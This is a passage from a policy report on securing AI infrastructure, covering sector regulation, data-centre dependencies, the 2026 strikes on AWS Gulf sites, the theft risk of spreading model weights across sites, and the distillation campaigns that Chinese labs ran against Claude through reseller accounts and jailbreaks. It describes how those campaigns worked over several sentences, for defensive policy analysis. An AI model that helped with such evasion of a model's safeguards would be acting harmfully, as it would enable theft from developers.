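
Electricity, nuclear power and chemicals are designated sectors, but their binding rules came from separate statutes. The main nuclear law dates from 1954, more than forty years before the government designated any sectors.

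| Industry | Statute | Enforcer | Main sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Energy Policy Act of 2005 | North American Electric Reliability Corporation, overseen by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission | Fines, originally up to $1 million per violation per day and since raised for inflation |
| Nuclear power | Atomic Energy Act of 1954 | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Fines, suspension or loss of the licence, prosecution for wilful violations |
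| Chemicals, until July 2023 | Homeland Security Appropriations Act of 2007, passed in 2006; replaced by a 2014 act | Department of Homeland Security, later through CISA | Fines of up to $25,000 a day before inflation; orders to stop operating |

After a blackout in August 2003 cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, Congress replaced the electricity industry's voluntary reliability standards with mandatory ones. The industry's own reliability body drafts the standards, and a federal commission approves them or sends them back. The commission can also order the body to address a particular danger. After gunfire disabled 17 transformers at a California substation in 2013, the commission gave the body 90 days to write a standard on physical security. In 2019, one utility accepted a $10 million penalty for 127 violations of the cybersecurity standards.

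This system suits a network in which one company's failure can cut off its neighbours' customers. AI services are less connected in this way, so the better argument for copying the system is that developers know the technology and officials do not. The danger is that companies would write standards they already meet.

Nuclear regulation is stricter because a company needs a licence before it can build or run a reactor. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines the attackers a site must be able to defeat, and it tests the guards with mock attacks at least every three years. The danger of the material is enough to justify regulation, so the commission does not have to prove that a plant is vital to the economy. Many of the safety rules date from the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979.

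The rules for chemical plants were closer to the thresholds proposed for AI. A site that held more than a set quantity of any of about 300 listed substances had to report it. Homeland Security then assessed the risk, and sites in its four high-risk tiers had to submit a security plan and accept inspections. The department set 18 performance standards, such as controlling access and vetting staff, and let each site decide how to meet them.

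Congress had to keep renewing the chemical programme. In 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 for a two-year extension, but an objection blocked the bill in the Senate and the programme lapsed. CISA's chemical inspectors kept advising plants that wanted help, but in its 2026 budget request the agency proposed eliminating all of their posts.

The nuclear and chemical rules both cover theft as well as sabotage, because a thief could use the material as a weapon elsewhere. Congress has already written infrastructure security rules against harm that happens away from the site. It could do the same for model weights, but it would have to write the duty to guard against theft into the statute, since neither regime derives that duty from the definition of critical infrastructure.

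### The record of the voluntary model

The best evidence that voluntary help works comes from elections. The National Association of Secretaries of State, which had opposed the designation in 2017, wrote to the Secretary of Homeland Security in February 2025 praising the services that came with it, including assessments of polling places, classified briefings and support after incidents. CISA had taken no control of elections, and it had won over many of the officials who feared federal control.

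Elsewhere, participation has been uneven. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2013 study that found strong communities of interest in fewer than half of the sixteen sectors. They were strongest where a trade association already united the companies and the threat was fairly specific. Frontier AI has few companies, and they face some of the same spies, so participation may be better than average there. But they also compete fiercely, which gives each a reason to hide a breach from the others.

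Auditors have had trouble establishing what the partnerships achieve. GAO told Congress in 2014 that Homeland Security did not systematically record why companies accepted or declined its surveys, or whether they improved their security afterwards. In 2023 GAO found that only one lead agency, the Environmental Protection Agency, had procedures for tracking whether its work was effective. Officials at the lead agencies complained that they had little or no dedicated money for this work. There is therefore little evidence of how many attacks the partnerships' extensive activity has prevented.

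CISA has less to offer now than when most of those studies appeared. It has lost about a third of its staff, and McKay reported that it has also scaled back its help to infrastructure operators. In September 2025, state cybersecurity officials had already reported weaker support from CISA's regional offices. President Trump has nominated Michael LoSapio, Palantir's chief information security officer, to run the agency, and the Senate scheduled his hearing for 19 November 2026.

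Some companies are organising without waiting for the government. In May 2026, several industries launched the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure to change how the country plans for a major cyber crisis (Geller, 2026, *New cybersecurity industry coalition aims to lead US critical infrastructure protection*). A private alliance can plan and share warnings, but it cannot supply classified intelligence or force a careless member to improve.

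### Whether companies would protect enough without rules

The main argument for binding rules is that companies weigh the cost of security against their own losses and ignore everyone else's. In January 2019, on the coldest day of the year, a fire at a gas facility in Michigan led the governor to ask residents to turn down their heating, and car makers halted production. The utility bore the cost of its damaged equipment and lost business, but other companies had losses too.

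The same calculation applies to model weights. In the earlier illustration, a file has a 10 per cent chance of theft each year, and a theft costs the developer $5 billion. Suppose that a theft would also cost other people $10 billion, and that better security would cost $400 million a year and halve the chance of theft.

Annual saving to the developer: 0.05 × $5 billion = $250 million

Annual saving to everyone: 0.05 × $15 billion = $750 million

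The developer would lose $150 million a year by buying the extra security, while the country as a whole would gain $350 million. A well-run company could judge the risk correctly and still make the wrong choice for the public. A 2011 study cited by the Congressional Research Service found that, in practice, companies' own cost-benefit analysis was the most important factor in their spending, and that many owners thought the government would or should cover the wider losses from a terrorist attack.

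This argument is stronger for weights than for data centres. Customers notice an outage and can take their business elsewhere, so the developer already has a reason to prevent one. It has less reason to prevent the theft of a model, because the victims may never have been its customers. However, the calculation depends on how much those victims would lose, and nobody has a reliable estimate. If a theft cost others only $2 billion, the extra security would save $350 million a year, which is less than it would cost.

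Opponents of new rules worry about delay and duplication. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization*, a consultancy's account of a GAO panel, notes that one incident at a utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition. The staff who fill in those reports may also be the people trying to stop the break-in. Detailed rules can also become outdated quickly in an industry that replaces its best models every few months. Performance standards like those for chemical plants would reduce that problem, because a developer could change its defences without waiting for a new rule.

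Companies also worry that the government will fail to protect the information it collects. In January 2024 hackers broke into the CISA system that held chemical plants' security plans and vulnerability assessments. CISA found no evidence that the hackers had taken any data, but it warned companies that they might have had access to it. The programme that required the plans had lapsed six months earlier. The Federal Register (2024) shows that CISA was still managing access to its old records that November.

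A thief who obtained an equivalent collection of plans for AI would learn where each developer keeps its weights and which defences are weakest. Regulators could avoid creating one by reading the plans on each developer's premises and keeping only their own conclusions. That would require trained inspectors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant, while CISA has proposed to cut the inspectors it once used for chemical facilities.

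Rules and partnerships can also reinforce each other. In the oil and gas industry, companies have worked on shared security standards most actively in heavily regulated areas such as offshore drilling. They do not appear to have done anything comparable onshore, where regulation is lighter. Offshore accidents may have encouraged both the regulation and the cooperation, so the comparison does not prove that one caused the other, but it is evidence against the fear that binding rules would drive AI companies out of voluntary programmes.

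## Protecting training compute as infrastructure

HSPD-7's methods would work at an AI training campus with little change, whether or not the campus is vital enough to designate as critical infrastructure. Officials can map the campus, guards can watch its fence, and engineers can repair it after a failure.

### Size and concentration

Meta announced in 2025 that its Louisiana campus could eventually draw five gigawatts, five times as much as the one-gigawatt example used so far. The United Arab Emirates also plans a five-gigawatt complex. OpenAI was expected to take a fifth of it but had still not signed a lease in September 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Amazon planned $220 billion in capital spending for 2026, most of it for new infrastructure, according to *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas,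 2026).

Large training sites are hard to hide. Epoch AI, a research institute, already tracks the biggest ones using satellite images and building permits. The mapping programme in paragraph 31 of HSPD-7 could do the same with sharper images and the owners' help. Attackers can buy satellite images too, so a federal map's value would come from the details it added, such as which substation feeds which building.

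The sites are also concentrated. Northern Virginia has the world's largest cluster of data centres, and three companies hold most of the market. This makes protection easier, because officials have fewer places to guard and fewer owners to brief, but it makes a regional failure worse. In July 2024 a fault on one transmission line in Northern Virginia led about 60 data centres to switch to backup power. The grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand within seconds, and operators had to act quickly to bring the voltage back down. Weather is another shared danger. The American Security Project cites an analysis of 97 data centre markets in which 79 per cent faced acute risks such as flooding, wildfire or extreme wind.

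### What a campus depends on

*Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), President Trump's July 2025 order published in the Federal Register, lists the "Covered Components" that data centre projects need, including transmission lines, gas pipelines, substations, transformers, turbines, chips, network switches and data storage. Trump wanted to speed up the projects' construction, but the list also identifies parts of a campus that an attacker could target.

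The replacement times below are rough, and they assume that the owner has no spare.

| Dependency | What happens if it fails | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|
| Large transformer | Part or all of the campus loses grid power | One to three years |
| Cooling | Chips overheat and shut down within minutes | Days for a pump, months for a large plant |
| Fibre connection | Chips keep running but cannot reach users or other sites | Hours or days |
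| AI chips | The affected halls stand idle | Months, depending on supply |
| Building | The site closes | A year or more |

Large transformers are the hardest of these to replace quickly relative to their price. Manufacturers often build them to order for one substation, so a utility cannot always borrow a neighbour's. In 2025 buyers typically waited about two and a half years for one. A spare costs millions of dollars, a small fraction of the cost of the campus it would serve.

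Data centres' need for water is easier to overlook. A large data centre can use up to five million gallons a day for cooling, according to the American Security Project, and the supplier is often a small local utility with few IT staff. In November 2023 hackers from Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps broke into a controller at the water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and forced staff to run the system by hand. Volt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, spent ten months inside a small Massachusetts utility that supplies both electricity and water. Neither attack targeted a data centre, and the American Security Project found little research on the water systems that serve AI sites. Dividing infrastructure into sectors makes this gap likely, since no lead agency is responsible for the link between water systems and data centres.

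Chips have the longest supply chain. Most advanced AI chips come from factories in Taiwan, and three companies make nearly all the high-speed memory packaged with them. An owner who lost half a million chips would have to wait in line with every other buyer for replacements. The American Security Project says that American companies also buy circuit boards, cooling equipment and optical networking parts from Chinese manufacturers, which creates a risk of hidden surveillance devices as well as shortages. Guards at the campus gate can't prevent either, but purchasing rules and stockpiles might help.

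### The 2026 strikes in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026 Iran's Revolutionary Guard attacked Amazon Web Services data centres. The American Security Project calls this the first publicly confirmed military attack on AI-capable data centres. The targets were general cloud sites, but they depended on the same kinds of power, cooling and equipment as frontier training campuses.

AWS divides each of its regions into at least three zones, each with one or more data centres. The zones are far enough apart that a fire or power cut should affect only one. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) reported that drones hit two of the company's sites in the United Arab Emirates and that another landed near a third site, in Bahrain. Much of the damage came from the response to the strikes. 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai* reported that the fire department shut off both the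 grid supply and the generators at one Emirati site while it fought the fire. Water from fire suppression then damaged equipment, and cooling systems failed.

*War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) reports that the strikes disabled two of the three Emirati zones at once. Customers lost basic services such as rented servers, file storage and databases. Three large Emirati banks and the payment companies Hubpay and Alaan reported outages, and the ride-hailing and food-delivery app Careem went down.

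Accounts differ on how far the disruption spread. Chan described it as localised and limited, unlike the worldwide outages that AWS software faults have caused. Christian wrote of "regional and global disruptions", but the affected companies he named all served the Gulf. The evidence fits Chan's description better, although "limited" understates an outage that stopped several banks.

The repairs have taken far longer than the first reports suggested:

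| Date in 2026 | Position |
|---|---|
| 1 March | AWS expects to need several hours to reconnect the first damaged zone |
| 30 April | Neither region can support customers' applications; AWS has suspended billing |
| 21 July | Iran says cruise missiles have destroyed Amazon's main site in Bahrain; Amazon does not confirm it |
| 15 September | AWS says it cannot restore data held only in one Emirati zone or only in Bahrain |

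The April update comes from Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage*. BTW Media's *IRGC claims cruise missiles destroyed AWS Bahrain infrastructure* pointed out that the Bahrain region was already down when Iran made its July claim. The length of the outage is therefore not evidence for or against the claim. In September, AWS was still replacing equipment and gave no date for reopening.

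Backups mattered more than physical security. AWS said most customers had resumed work in other regions by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach. The customers who lost data permanently had kept it in one place. Spreading data across several zones in Bahrain did not help either, because the damage exceeded what AWS had designed its multi-zone services to withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026). The zones in an AWS region are all within 100 kilometres of each other, which is far enough apart to protect against a fire but not a war.

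Banks, hospitals and government bodies often have to keep their data inside the country to protect it. Some customers therefore could not lawfully move their data to a working region abroad, and their services stayed offline. Governments could avoid this by approving a foreign backup site before an emergency.

### Sites outside US territory

American officials have little say over how a site in the Gulf is defended. The guards, fences and cameras at AWS sites are meant to stop intruders, and protection from missiles depends on the host country's air defences. HSPD-7 addressed foreign dependencies by directing the State Department to work with other governments to strengthen the protection of American infrastructure. The Department of Homeland Security later helped compile a list of foreign sites whose loss would hurt the United States, and WikiLeaks published a version of it in 2010. A Gulf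 campus could be added to such a list, but that would not oblige anyone to defend it.

The American Security Project notes that no legal framework defines what the US government owes to privately owned American AI sites abroad, or who is liable if an attack disrupts them. It fears that host countries will turn to Chinese suppliers if American data centres draw missile attacks. There is little evidence for this so far. The companies announced the plan for the Emirati campus in May 2025, and the campus still lacks a lease with OpenAI, but the delay may have other causes.

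In the United States, sabotage is the more likely danger. According to the think tank, attackers have already thrown homemade explosives at generators and other outdoor equipment at data centres. Barriers, cameras and local police can help against such attacks, so conventional site protection is more useful in Virginia than it was in Bahrain.

### A month without power

Suppose a one-gigawatt campus with half a million chips is 40 days into a 60-day training run. An electrical transformer fails, and power takes 30 days to return.

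The loss depends on checkpoints, which are saved copies of the training run. A checkpoint holds the weights and the running averages that the training program uses to decide its next adjustments. For a model with a trillion weights it might take up 14 terabytes, which a connection of 100 gigabits per second can send to another site in about 19 minutes. If the developer saves one every hour and needs two days to restart the machines, the delay is:

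Delay = outage + restart + work since the last checkpoint

With checkpoints: 30 days + 2 days + up to 1 hour = about 32 days

Without checkpoints: 30 days + 2 days + 40 days = 72 days

The checkpoint saves 40 days of computing, but it cannot recover the month in which the chips stood idle. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour for each chip, that idle time is worth $720 million:

500,000 chips × 720 hours × $2 = $720 million

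A spare transformer that cost $10 million would pay for itself if it shortened one such outage by half a day. The owner bears most of the loss from an outage, so it has a strong reason to buy a spare even without a federal rule. Spares may be hard to get, however, and a lead agency could help by organising a shared stock, as parts of the electricity industry already do.

A second campus would reduce the delay further. If it could lend half as much capacity as the original campus during the month-long outage, it would complete 15 of the remaining 20 days' work. The original campus would then need five more days, so the new model would be about 15 days late, plus the time spent moving and restarting. The second campus would have to delay its own work.

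The outage does more immediate harm if the campus also handles, say, a tenth of the developer's inference. If its other sites can raise their inference output by 5 per cent, they can take on 4.5 per cent of total demand, leaving 5.5 per cent unserved. The developer could close the gap by pausing training elsewhere and using the freed chips to answer requests, although setting them up might take hours or days.

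Training sites can therefore serve as a reserve for inference, and a plan for keeping AI services running should specify when developers will pause training to free those chips. This function-centred protection may do more for the public in the first week than guarding the damaged campus. The American Security Project, a think tank that argues for redundancy, describes a fully fault-tolerant data centre as one that duplicates a site's power, cooling and AI hardware. Such duplication could make sense where an interruption would endanger patients or soldiers. The case seems weaker for training, where an interruption mostly causes delay and checkpoints are far cheaper than a duplicate campus.

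Where the checkpoints are stored still matters, because a fire may destroy disks that a power cut would leave intact. If the developer had last sent a checkpoint to another site a week before such a fire, it would lose that week's work as well. If it had sent none, it could lose the whole run, as some AWS customers lost their data.

### Misuse of a site that is working normally

HSPD-7 offers less help when a site works perfectly for the wrong customer. A foreign company that cannot buy advanced American chips can try to rent them over the internet. With the chips assumed in this example, a customer who rented 10,000 of them for 30 days could perform about 10²⁵ operations:

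10,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × (2.6 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 10²⁵ operations

At $2 an hour, that would cost about $14 million and use 2 per cent of the campus. No alarm would sound and no service would fail. A better fence would not prevent this, because the person using the chips would be a customer.

Export controls mainly restrict where companies send chips, but a customer abroad can rent a chip that stays in a Virginia data center. The Commerce Department proposed a rule in January 2024 that would have made American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report some large training runs, but it did not finish the rule before the administration changed. A bill that the House passed in January 2026 would extend export controls to remote access. Either measure would depend on the operator knowing who its customer is, since a banned company could rent through a subsidiary or a reseller. Operators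 can also see how many chips a customer is using more easily than they can see what the customer is computing.

An attacker could also use a working data centre to disrupt the grid. The American Security Project warns that someone who controlled a site's work scheduling could suddenly raise or cut its demand by more than 100 megawatts, which could set off failures elsewhere. Neighbours would then lose power even though the data centre itself survived. Grid operators can reduce this danger by limiting how fast a large customer's demand may change, whether or not the site is itself critical.

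### Training spread over several sites

Developers are also learning to train a single model in several places, which weakens the idea of one vital campus. Usually, each site trains its own copy of the model on different data, and the sites then combine their adjustments to keep the copies identical. Google trained its largest Gemini model this way across several data centres in 2023, and Microsoft has since linked sites in Wisconsin and Georgia for joint training.

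The connection between sites limits how well training can be split across them. For a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each, a full set of adjustments is two terabytes. If each training step takes 20 seconds, sending a full set after every step would require 800 gigabits per second. Researchers at Google DeepMind showed in 2023 that sites could work alone for 500 steps before exchanging results, which would cut the average in this example to 1.6 gigabits per second. They tested the method on models far smaller than today's, so the saving may be smaller for frontier models.

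Suppose four equal sites share the training run from the earlier example and one loses power on day 40. The other three could finish the remaining 20 days' work in about 27 days, so the model would be a week late instead of a month. No single site would be vital, although the four together might be. The fibre connecting the sites and the software coordinating them would matter more, and officials who protected only the largest campus could miss both. Listing the developer as a systemically important entity would fit this arrangement better than listing an individual site. However, extra sites, like spare copies of the weights, give thieves more places from which to try to steal the model.

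### Less hardware for the same ability

Suppose better training methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds every year. A model that needed a one-gigawatt campus for a month could be trained in the same time on about 333 megawatts a year later, 111 after two years and 37 after three. The site needed after three years would be well below the 100-megawatt threshold that the American Security Project favours. A power transformer ordered at the start would by then have been in service for only about six months.

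The largest campuses still matter, because developers usually use the savings to build more capable models, so whoever has the most computing power can still expect an advantage at the frontier. These campuses are therefore the right sites to guard if the goal is to preserve an American lead. Guarding them would keep a dangerous ability out of the wrong hands for only a few years, however, because smaller sites will eventually be able to produce it.

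### Federal help with building, and what happened to the security conditions

The federal government has treated AI data centres as strategic since at least January 2025, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure*. The order required the Departments of Defense and Energy each to find at least three sites on their land, if possible, that they could lease to companies for frontier AI data centres. Biden wanted the sites running at full capacity by the end of 2027.

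He defined a frontier AI data centre as any AI data centre able to develop, within a reasonable time, a model that roughly matched or surpassed the state of the art. This definition would have kept pace with efficiency gains better than a megawatt threshold, but someone would have had to judge whether each site qualified.

The leases were to carry security conditions, to the extent that the law allowed and the two departments thought them in the national interest. Companies would have had to:

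- follow federal standards for cyber, physical and supply-chain security, which expressly covered model weights;
- agree to work with the government on evaluating the risks of models developed or run at the site;
- report certain investors, and keep out people whom the departments considered a security risk.

The order also gave the Secretary of Defense a year to issue rules, with penalties, to protect computing hardware at sites on the department's land. Its definition of security measures covered unauthorised access as well as threats to a data centre's operation and the integrity of its information. Unauthorised access includes copying, which the 2001 definition of critical infrastructure leaves out. Biden could set these conditions without a new statute because the government owned the land, and a company that disliked the terms could build elsewhere. For the same reason, the conditions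 would not have applied to data centres on private land.

President Trump revoked the whole order on 23 July 2025, about six months before the hardware rules were due. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) objected to the diversity and climate requirements that Biden had attached to building on federal land, but not to the security conditions, which the revocation also removed.

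Executive Order 14318, Trump's replacement order, is mainly about construction. It offers loans, grants and tax incentives, speeds up environmental reviews and opens federal land. A project can qualify if it is large enough, has at least $500 million in committed spending, protects national security, or is selected by one of four cabinet secretaries. Leases on military bases are subject to "security and force protection considerations", but the order sets no security standard for chips or weights.

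The American Security Project argues that building more data centres can help protect a country's compute, because a country with spare sites can better withstand the loss of one. It reported that, as of May 2026, about 60 per cent of the capacity planned for 2027 had stalled, mainly because of constraints on power supply. But new sites add resilience only if they have spare capacity to take over a lost site's work and do not share its weak points.

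The think tank's budget calls for at least $500 billion more for AI computing by 2030 and $2 billion for cyber and physical defences, or at least $250 for capacity for every dollar of protection. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for high-security data centres for military and intelligence work, but standards for them had not appeared by June 2026. Congress has required the Pentagon to study, by December 2026, how to deter cyberattacks on defence data systems and the infrastructure that supports them. The Departments of Defense and Energy can still write strict security terms into their leases, but Executive Order 14318 does not require them to include the protections for chips and weights that Biden's order called for.

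## Why copying model weights escapes the infrastructure model

Spare transformers, second campuses and checkpoints help a developer restore service after a failure, but they don't help when someone copies its model weights. The original file still works, so the developer has nothing to restore and customers notice no change. The harm depends on what the thief can do with the model.

### Loss and copying

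Officials who protect infrastructure start by asking what would happen if an asset stopped working, then try to make failures rarer, shorter or less damaging. But after a theft of model weights, they would need to ask who has the model, what those people can do with it and how long it will stay useful.

In paragraph 33 of HSPD-7, the White House ordered a national warning system, based partly on an understanding of "baseline infrastructure operations", to help officials spot signs of an attack. A substation that goes dead has clearly departed from its baseline, but a server that sends a copy of a model's weights to a thief while answering customers as usual may show no change that anyone outside the company can see. The evidence is in access records and network logs, which normally only the developer or its cloud provider holds.

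In paragraph 34 of the directive, Bush told federal agencies to plan for "the recovery and reconstitution of essential capabilities" at their own facilities. Later resilience policy extended that aim to infrastructure generally. After a theft of weights, the developer still has its capability, but the thief has it too. Police might seize a server and a court might order the thief to delete the file, but neither could prove that no other copy existed.

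A bank can cancel a stolen card number and a company can change a stolen password, because each works only while the issuer accepts it. A developer can't revoke stolen weights this way, because they run on any suitable machine without the developer's permission. Even if the developer trains a new model, the thief can keep using the old one.

Helen Toner, who leads a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, said in her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that someone who steals a model gets its capabilities without the expert team, the months of research or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars needed to train it. The thief can then modify the model or build on it. The developer can look for signs of misuse and close accounts on its own service, but it can't do either when a stolen copy runs on a machine it doesn't control.

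### How spare copies change the two risks

Engineers usually protect a service by duplicating whatever it depends on. The Congressional Research Service describes this as making any single component less critical. Duplicating model weights protects against loss but increases the risk of theft.

Suppose a developer keeps its weights at n sites, and each site has a chance q of losing its copy in a given year. If the losses are independent, meaning that a loss at one site makes a loss at another no more likely, then:

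Chance of losing every copy = qⁿ

Now suppose that each site also has a chance p of a thief copying the file there. The thief needs to succeed only once. The chance that one site keeps its copy secret is 1 − p, so the chance that all n sites do is (1 − p)ⁿ, and:

Chance that at least one copy leaks = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p and q both at 1 per cent, the two risks move in opposite directions:

| Sites | Chance of losing every copy | Chance that at least one copy leaks |
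|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 2.0% |
| 5 | One in 10 billion | 4.9% |
| 20 | Practically zero | 18.2% |
| 100 | Practically zero | 63.4% |

A second site is well worth having as protection against loss. By the fifth, more sites add almost no protection, but each still raises the chance of a leak. To hold that chance at 1 per cent with 20 sites, the developer would have to cut the risk at each site from 1 per cent to about 0.05 per cent.

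The risk also grows over time. If the developer left copies at all 20 sites for three years, with the same annual risk, the chance of a leak would reach about 45 per cent. Deleting old copies therefore improves security, although an engineer who cared only about keeping the service running would see it as wasteful.

These figures hold only if sites fail independently, and often they don't. The Iranian strikes disabled two of Amazon's Emirati zones on the same day, and one stolen administrator's password might open every site that a developer uses. If 20 sites always failed together, the chance of losing every copy and the chance of a leak would both be 1 per cent. Shared weaknesses therefore make spare copies less useful against loss but also, for a given value of p, less dangerous, because a thief who can get into one site can already get into the others.

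Most real cases fall in between. Suppose that each year there is a 0.5 per cent chance that a flaw in shared software exposes all 20 sites, and a separate 0.5 per cent chance of theft at each site. The annual chance of a leak is then about 10 per cent. If the same probabilities apply to losing copies, the annual chance of losing every copy is about 0.5 per cent, nearly all of it from the shared flaw.

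Sites also differ in how secure they are. If nineteen sites each have a 0.1 per cent chance of a leak and one has a 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one leak is about 12 per cent, and most of that risk comes from the weak site. A spy who can compare the sites will go to the weak one first, so good average security gives little assurance that the weights are safe.

### Why the copies multiply

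A developer could reduce the risk of theft by keeping its weights in one building, but it could not serve many customers from there. Each group of chips that answers requests must hold its own copy of the weights in memory. At eight chips per copy, a site with 50,000 chips could hold about 6,000 copies of one model. Because these copies share the same guards, staff and network, the n in the formulas should count separately secured sites or operators rather than files.

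Even on that narrower count, n grows as the developer's business grows. A single site may not have enough chips to meet worldwide demand, and distance slows the model's responses. Customers who must keep their data in their own country, including some of those the Gulf strikes cut off, may also need the developer to run the model there.

Developers often run their models on machines that belong to other companies, so they need guarantees that those companies can't read the weights or customers' data. Anthropic sells access to its Claude models through outside cloud platforms as well as its own service, and it has announced a computing partnership with SpaceX. A white paper by Anthropic on "confidential inference" describes what a cloud provider would have to guarantee to keep customers' data, a model's weights or both secret on the provider's machines.

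A rule tied to one address would protect only the copy at that address. President Biden's lease conditions, for example, would have covered weights on federal land but not the same file at a private site. Abroad, the host country's police and courts would have authority over a copy, and American inspectors would have none of their own. Making the developer responsible for every copy, including those its contractors hold, would avoid this problem, but the legal duty would then attach to the information and its holder instead of a place.

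### Distillation

A competitor can also acquire much of a model's ability without taking any files. In distillation, a developer writes questions that exercise a particular skill, sends them to a stronger "teacher" model and records the answers, preferably with the reasoning behind them. The developer then discards the poor answers and trains its own "student" model on the rest until the student answers similarly.

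This can work on a small scale. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, published in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

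Distillation is legal in itself and very common. Google uses it to make the smaller, cheaper Flash versions of its Gemini models, as Toner pointed out. American developers object when competitors distill their models in breach of the terms of service, often under false names. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so laboratories there have accessed it through resellers that control large numbers of fraudulent accounts.

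Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges and about 24,000 accounts to three Chinese laboratories. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' questions with ordinary customers' requests. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax, one of the three laboratories, redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

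By September the numbers were much larger. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reported that Anthropic had attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to operators affiliated with Alibaba. Some laboratories also bought transcripts of other people's conversations from resellers. A model's answers can therefore reach a rival developer through a customer who does not know that anyone is saving them.

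Nothing at the data centre would look wrong during such a campaign, just as nothing would if a banned company rented chips through a reseller. Better protection for the building or the weights file would make no difference.

### NSTM-4 and the evidence of 2026

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies NSTM-4, a memorandum on distillation. He accused foreign entities, mostly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" against American models, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported. He said they used tens of thousands of proxy accounts and "jailbreaks", prompts written to get around a model's safeguards.

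According to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*, the government committed to tell AI companies about the tactics and actors involved, help the companies coordinate, develop best practices with them, and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable. The Next Web noted that the memorandum was a policy statement rather than a binding rule and came with no sanctions.

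In June President Trump ordered the military and intelligence agencies to protect frontier models from theft while adopting them faster, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*. In September the NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory on distillation. The agencies urged American developers to detect suspicious accounts and traffic, subtly alter answers when they suspect distillation, and share information with cloud platforms and resellers.

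Sharing information about attackers is also one of an infrastructure sector's main functions, so this part of the HSPD-7 system does apply to copying. But CISA could issue its advisory even if AI were not a designated sector, and designation would not remove what may be the largest obstacle to sharing between companies. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* cites reports that developers share little about distillation because they are unsure what antitrust law allows competitors to tell one another. It recommends that the antitrust agencies issue guidance and that Congress write an explicit exemption.

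Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. The three agencies called it the "core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, while Toner had told senators in April that it was unlikely to be the sole or even the primary factor. A US official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' operations said that engineering, algorithms, data and model design mattered too. Just Security, which supports a strong American response, accepted in the spring that the public record did not show how central distillation was to any one laboratory. Much of that record came from the American companies whose models the laboratories had used, and those companies have a commercial interest in the answer.

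Test scores cannot show how much of Chinese models' improvement came from distillation and how much from Chinese engineers' own work, as the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, has acknowledged. Its paper *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026) compared the best American and Chinese models on an index that combines more than 50 benchmarks. The American lead fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then rose to 9 that November. A later comparison put Claude Fable 5 at 163 and the Chinese model Kimi K3 at 158.

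A rough calculation suggests that distillation can matter without explaining all of a rival's progress. If the 151 million answers averaged 2,000 tokens each, they would total about 300 billion tokens, or 0.6 per cent of a 50-trillion-token training set. The rival would still have to find or make the rest and pay for the computing. But worked solutions to hard problems are far more useful per token than ordinary web pages, especially late in training.

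Better defences have since provided a different kind of evidence about how much distillation helps. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early signs that new methods had cut the data distillers collected by around 90 to 99 per cent. The following month, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that the Chinese company Z.AI had fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model. A person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to such safeguards. If that is right, distillation was giving Z.AI more than a marginal benefit. But this is a single anonymous account, and Z.AI still released a smaller model that month.

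Distillation also produces a less complete copy than theft. Kratsios himself wrote that the resulting models "do not replicate the full performance of the original", as quoted by Asia Times. A developer can also reduce distillation while it is under way, but has no such control once a thief has the weights. However, Toner warned that aggressive measures against distillation would probably flag legitimate customers too, and a customer wrongly suspected might receive altered answers without knowing it.

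### When the developer publishes the weights

The weights of an open-weight model are already public, so the government would have to protect something other than their secrecy. It could protect the authenticity of the file, since an attacker who replaced the official download with an altered version could reach thousands of organisations. Developers can guard against this by publishing a checksum, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters it. Officials could also protect the sites that distribute the model and the services that run it. The infrastructure model fits these cases well because the aim in each is to keep something working properly.

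Spare copies also protect a model from being lost. Once thousands of people have downloaded it, no bankruptcy, fire or government order is likely to make it disappear, and an extra copy reveals nothing new. According to the software vendor Kimchi, the search company Perplexity ran the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 on American and European machines in 2025 and sent no data to China. Perplexity's users therefore did not depend on DeepSeek's servers or goodwill.

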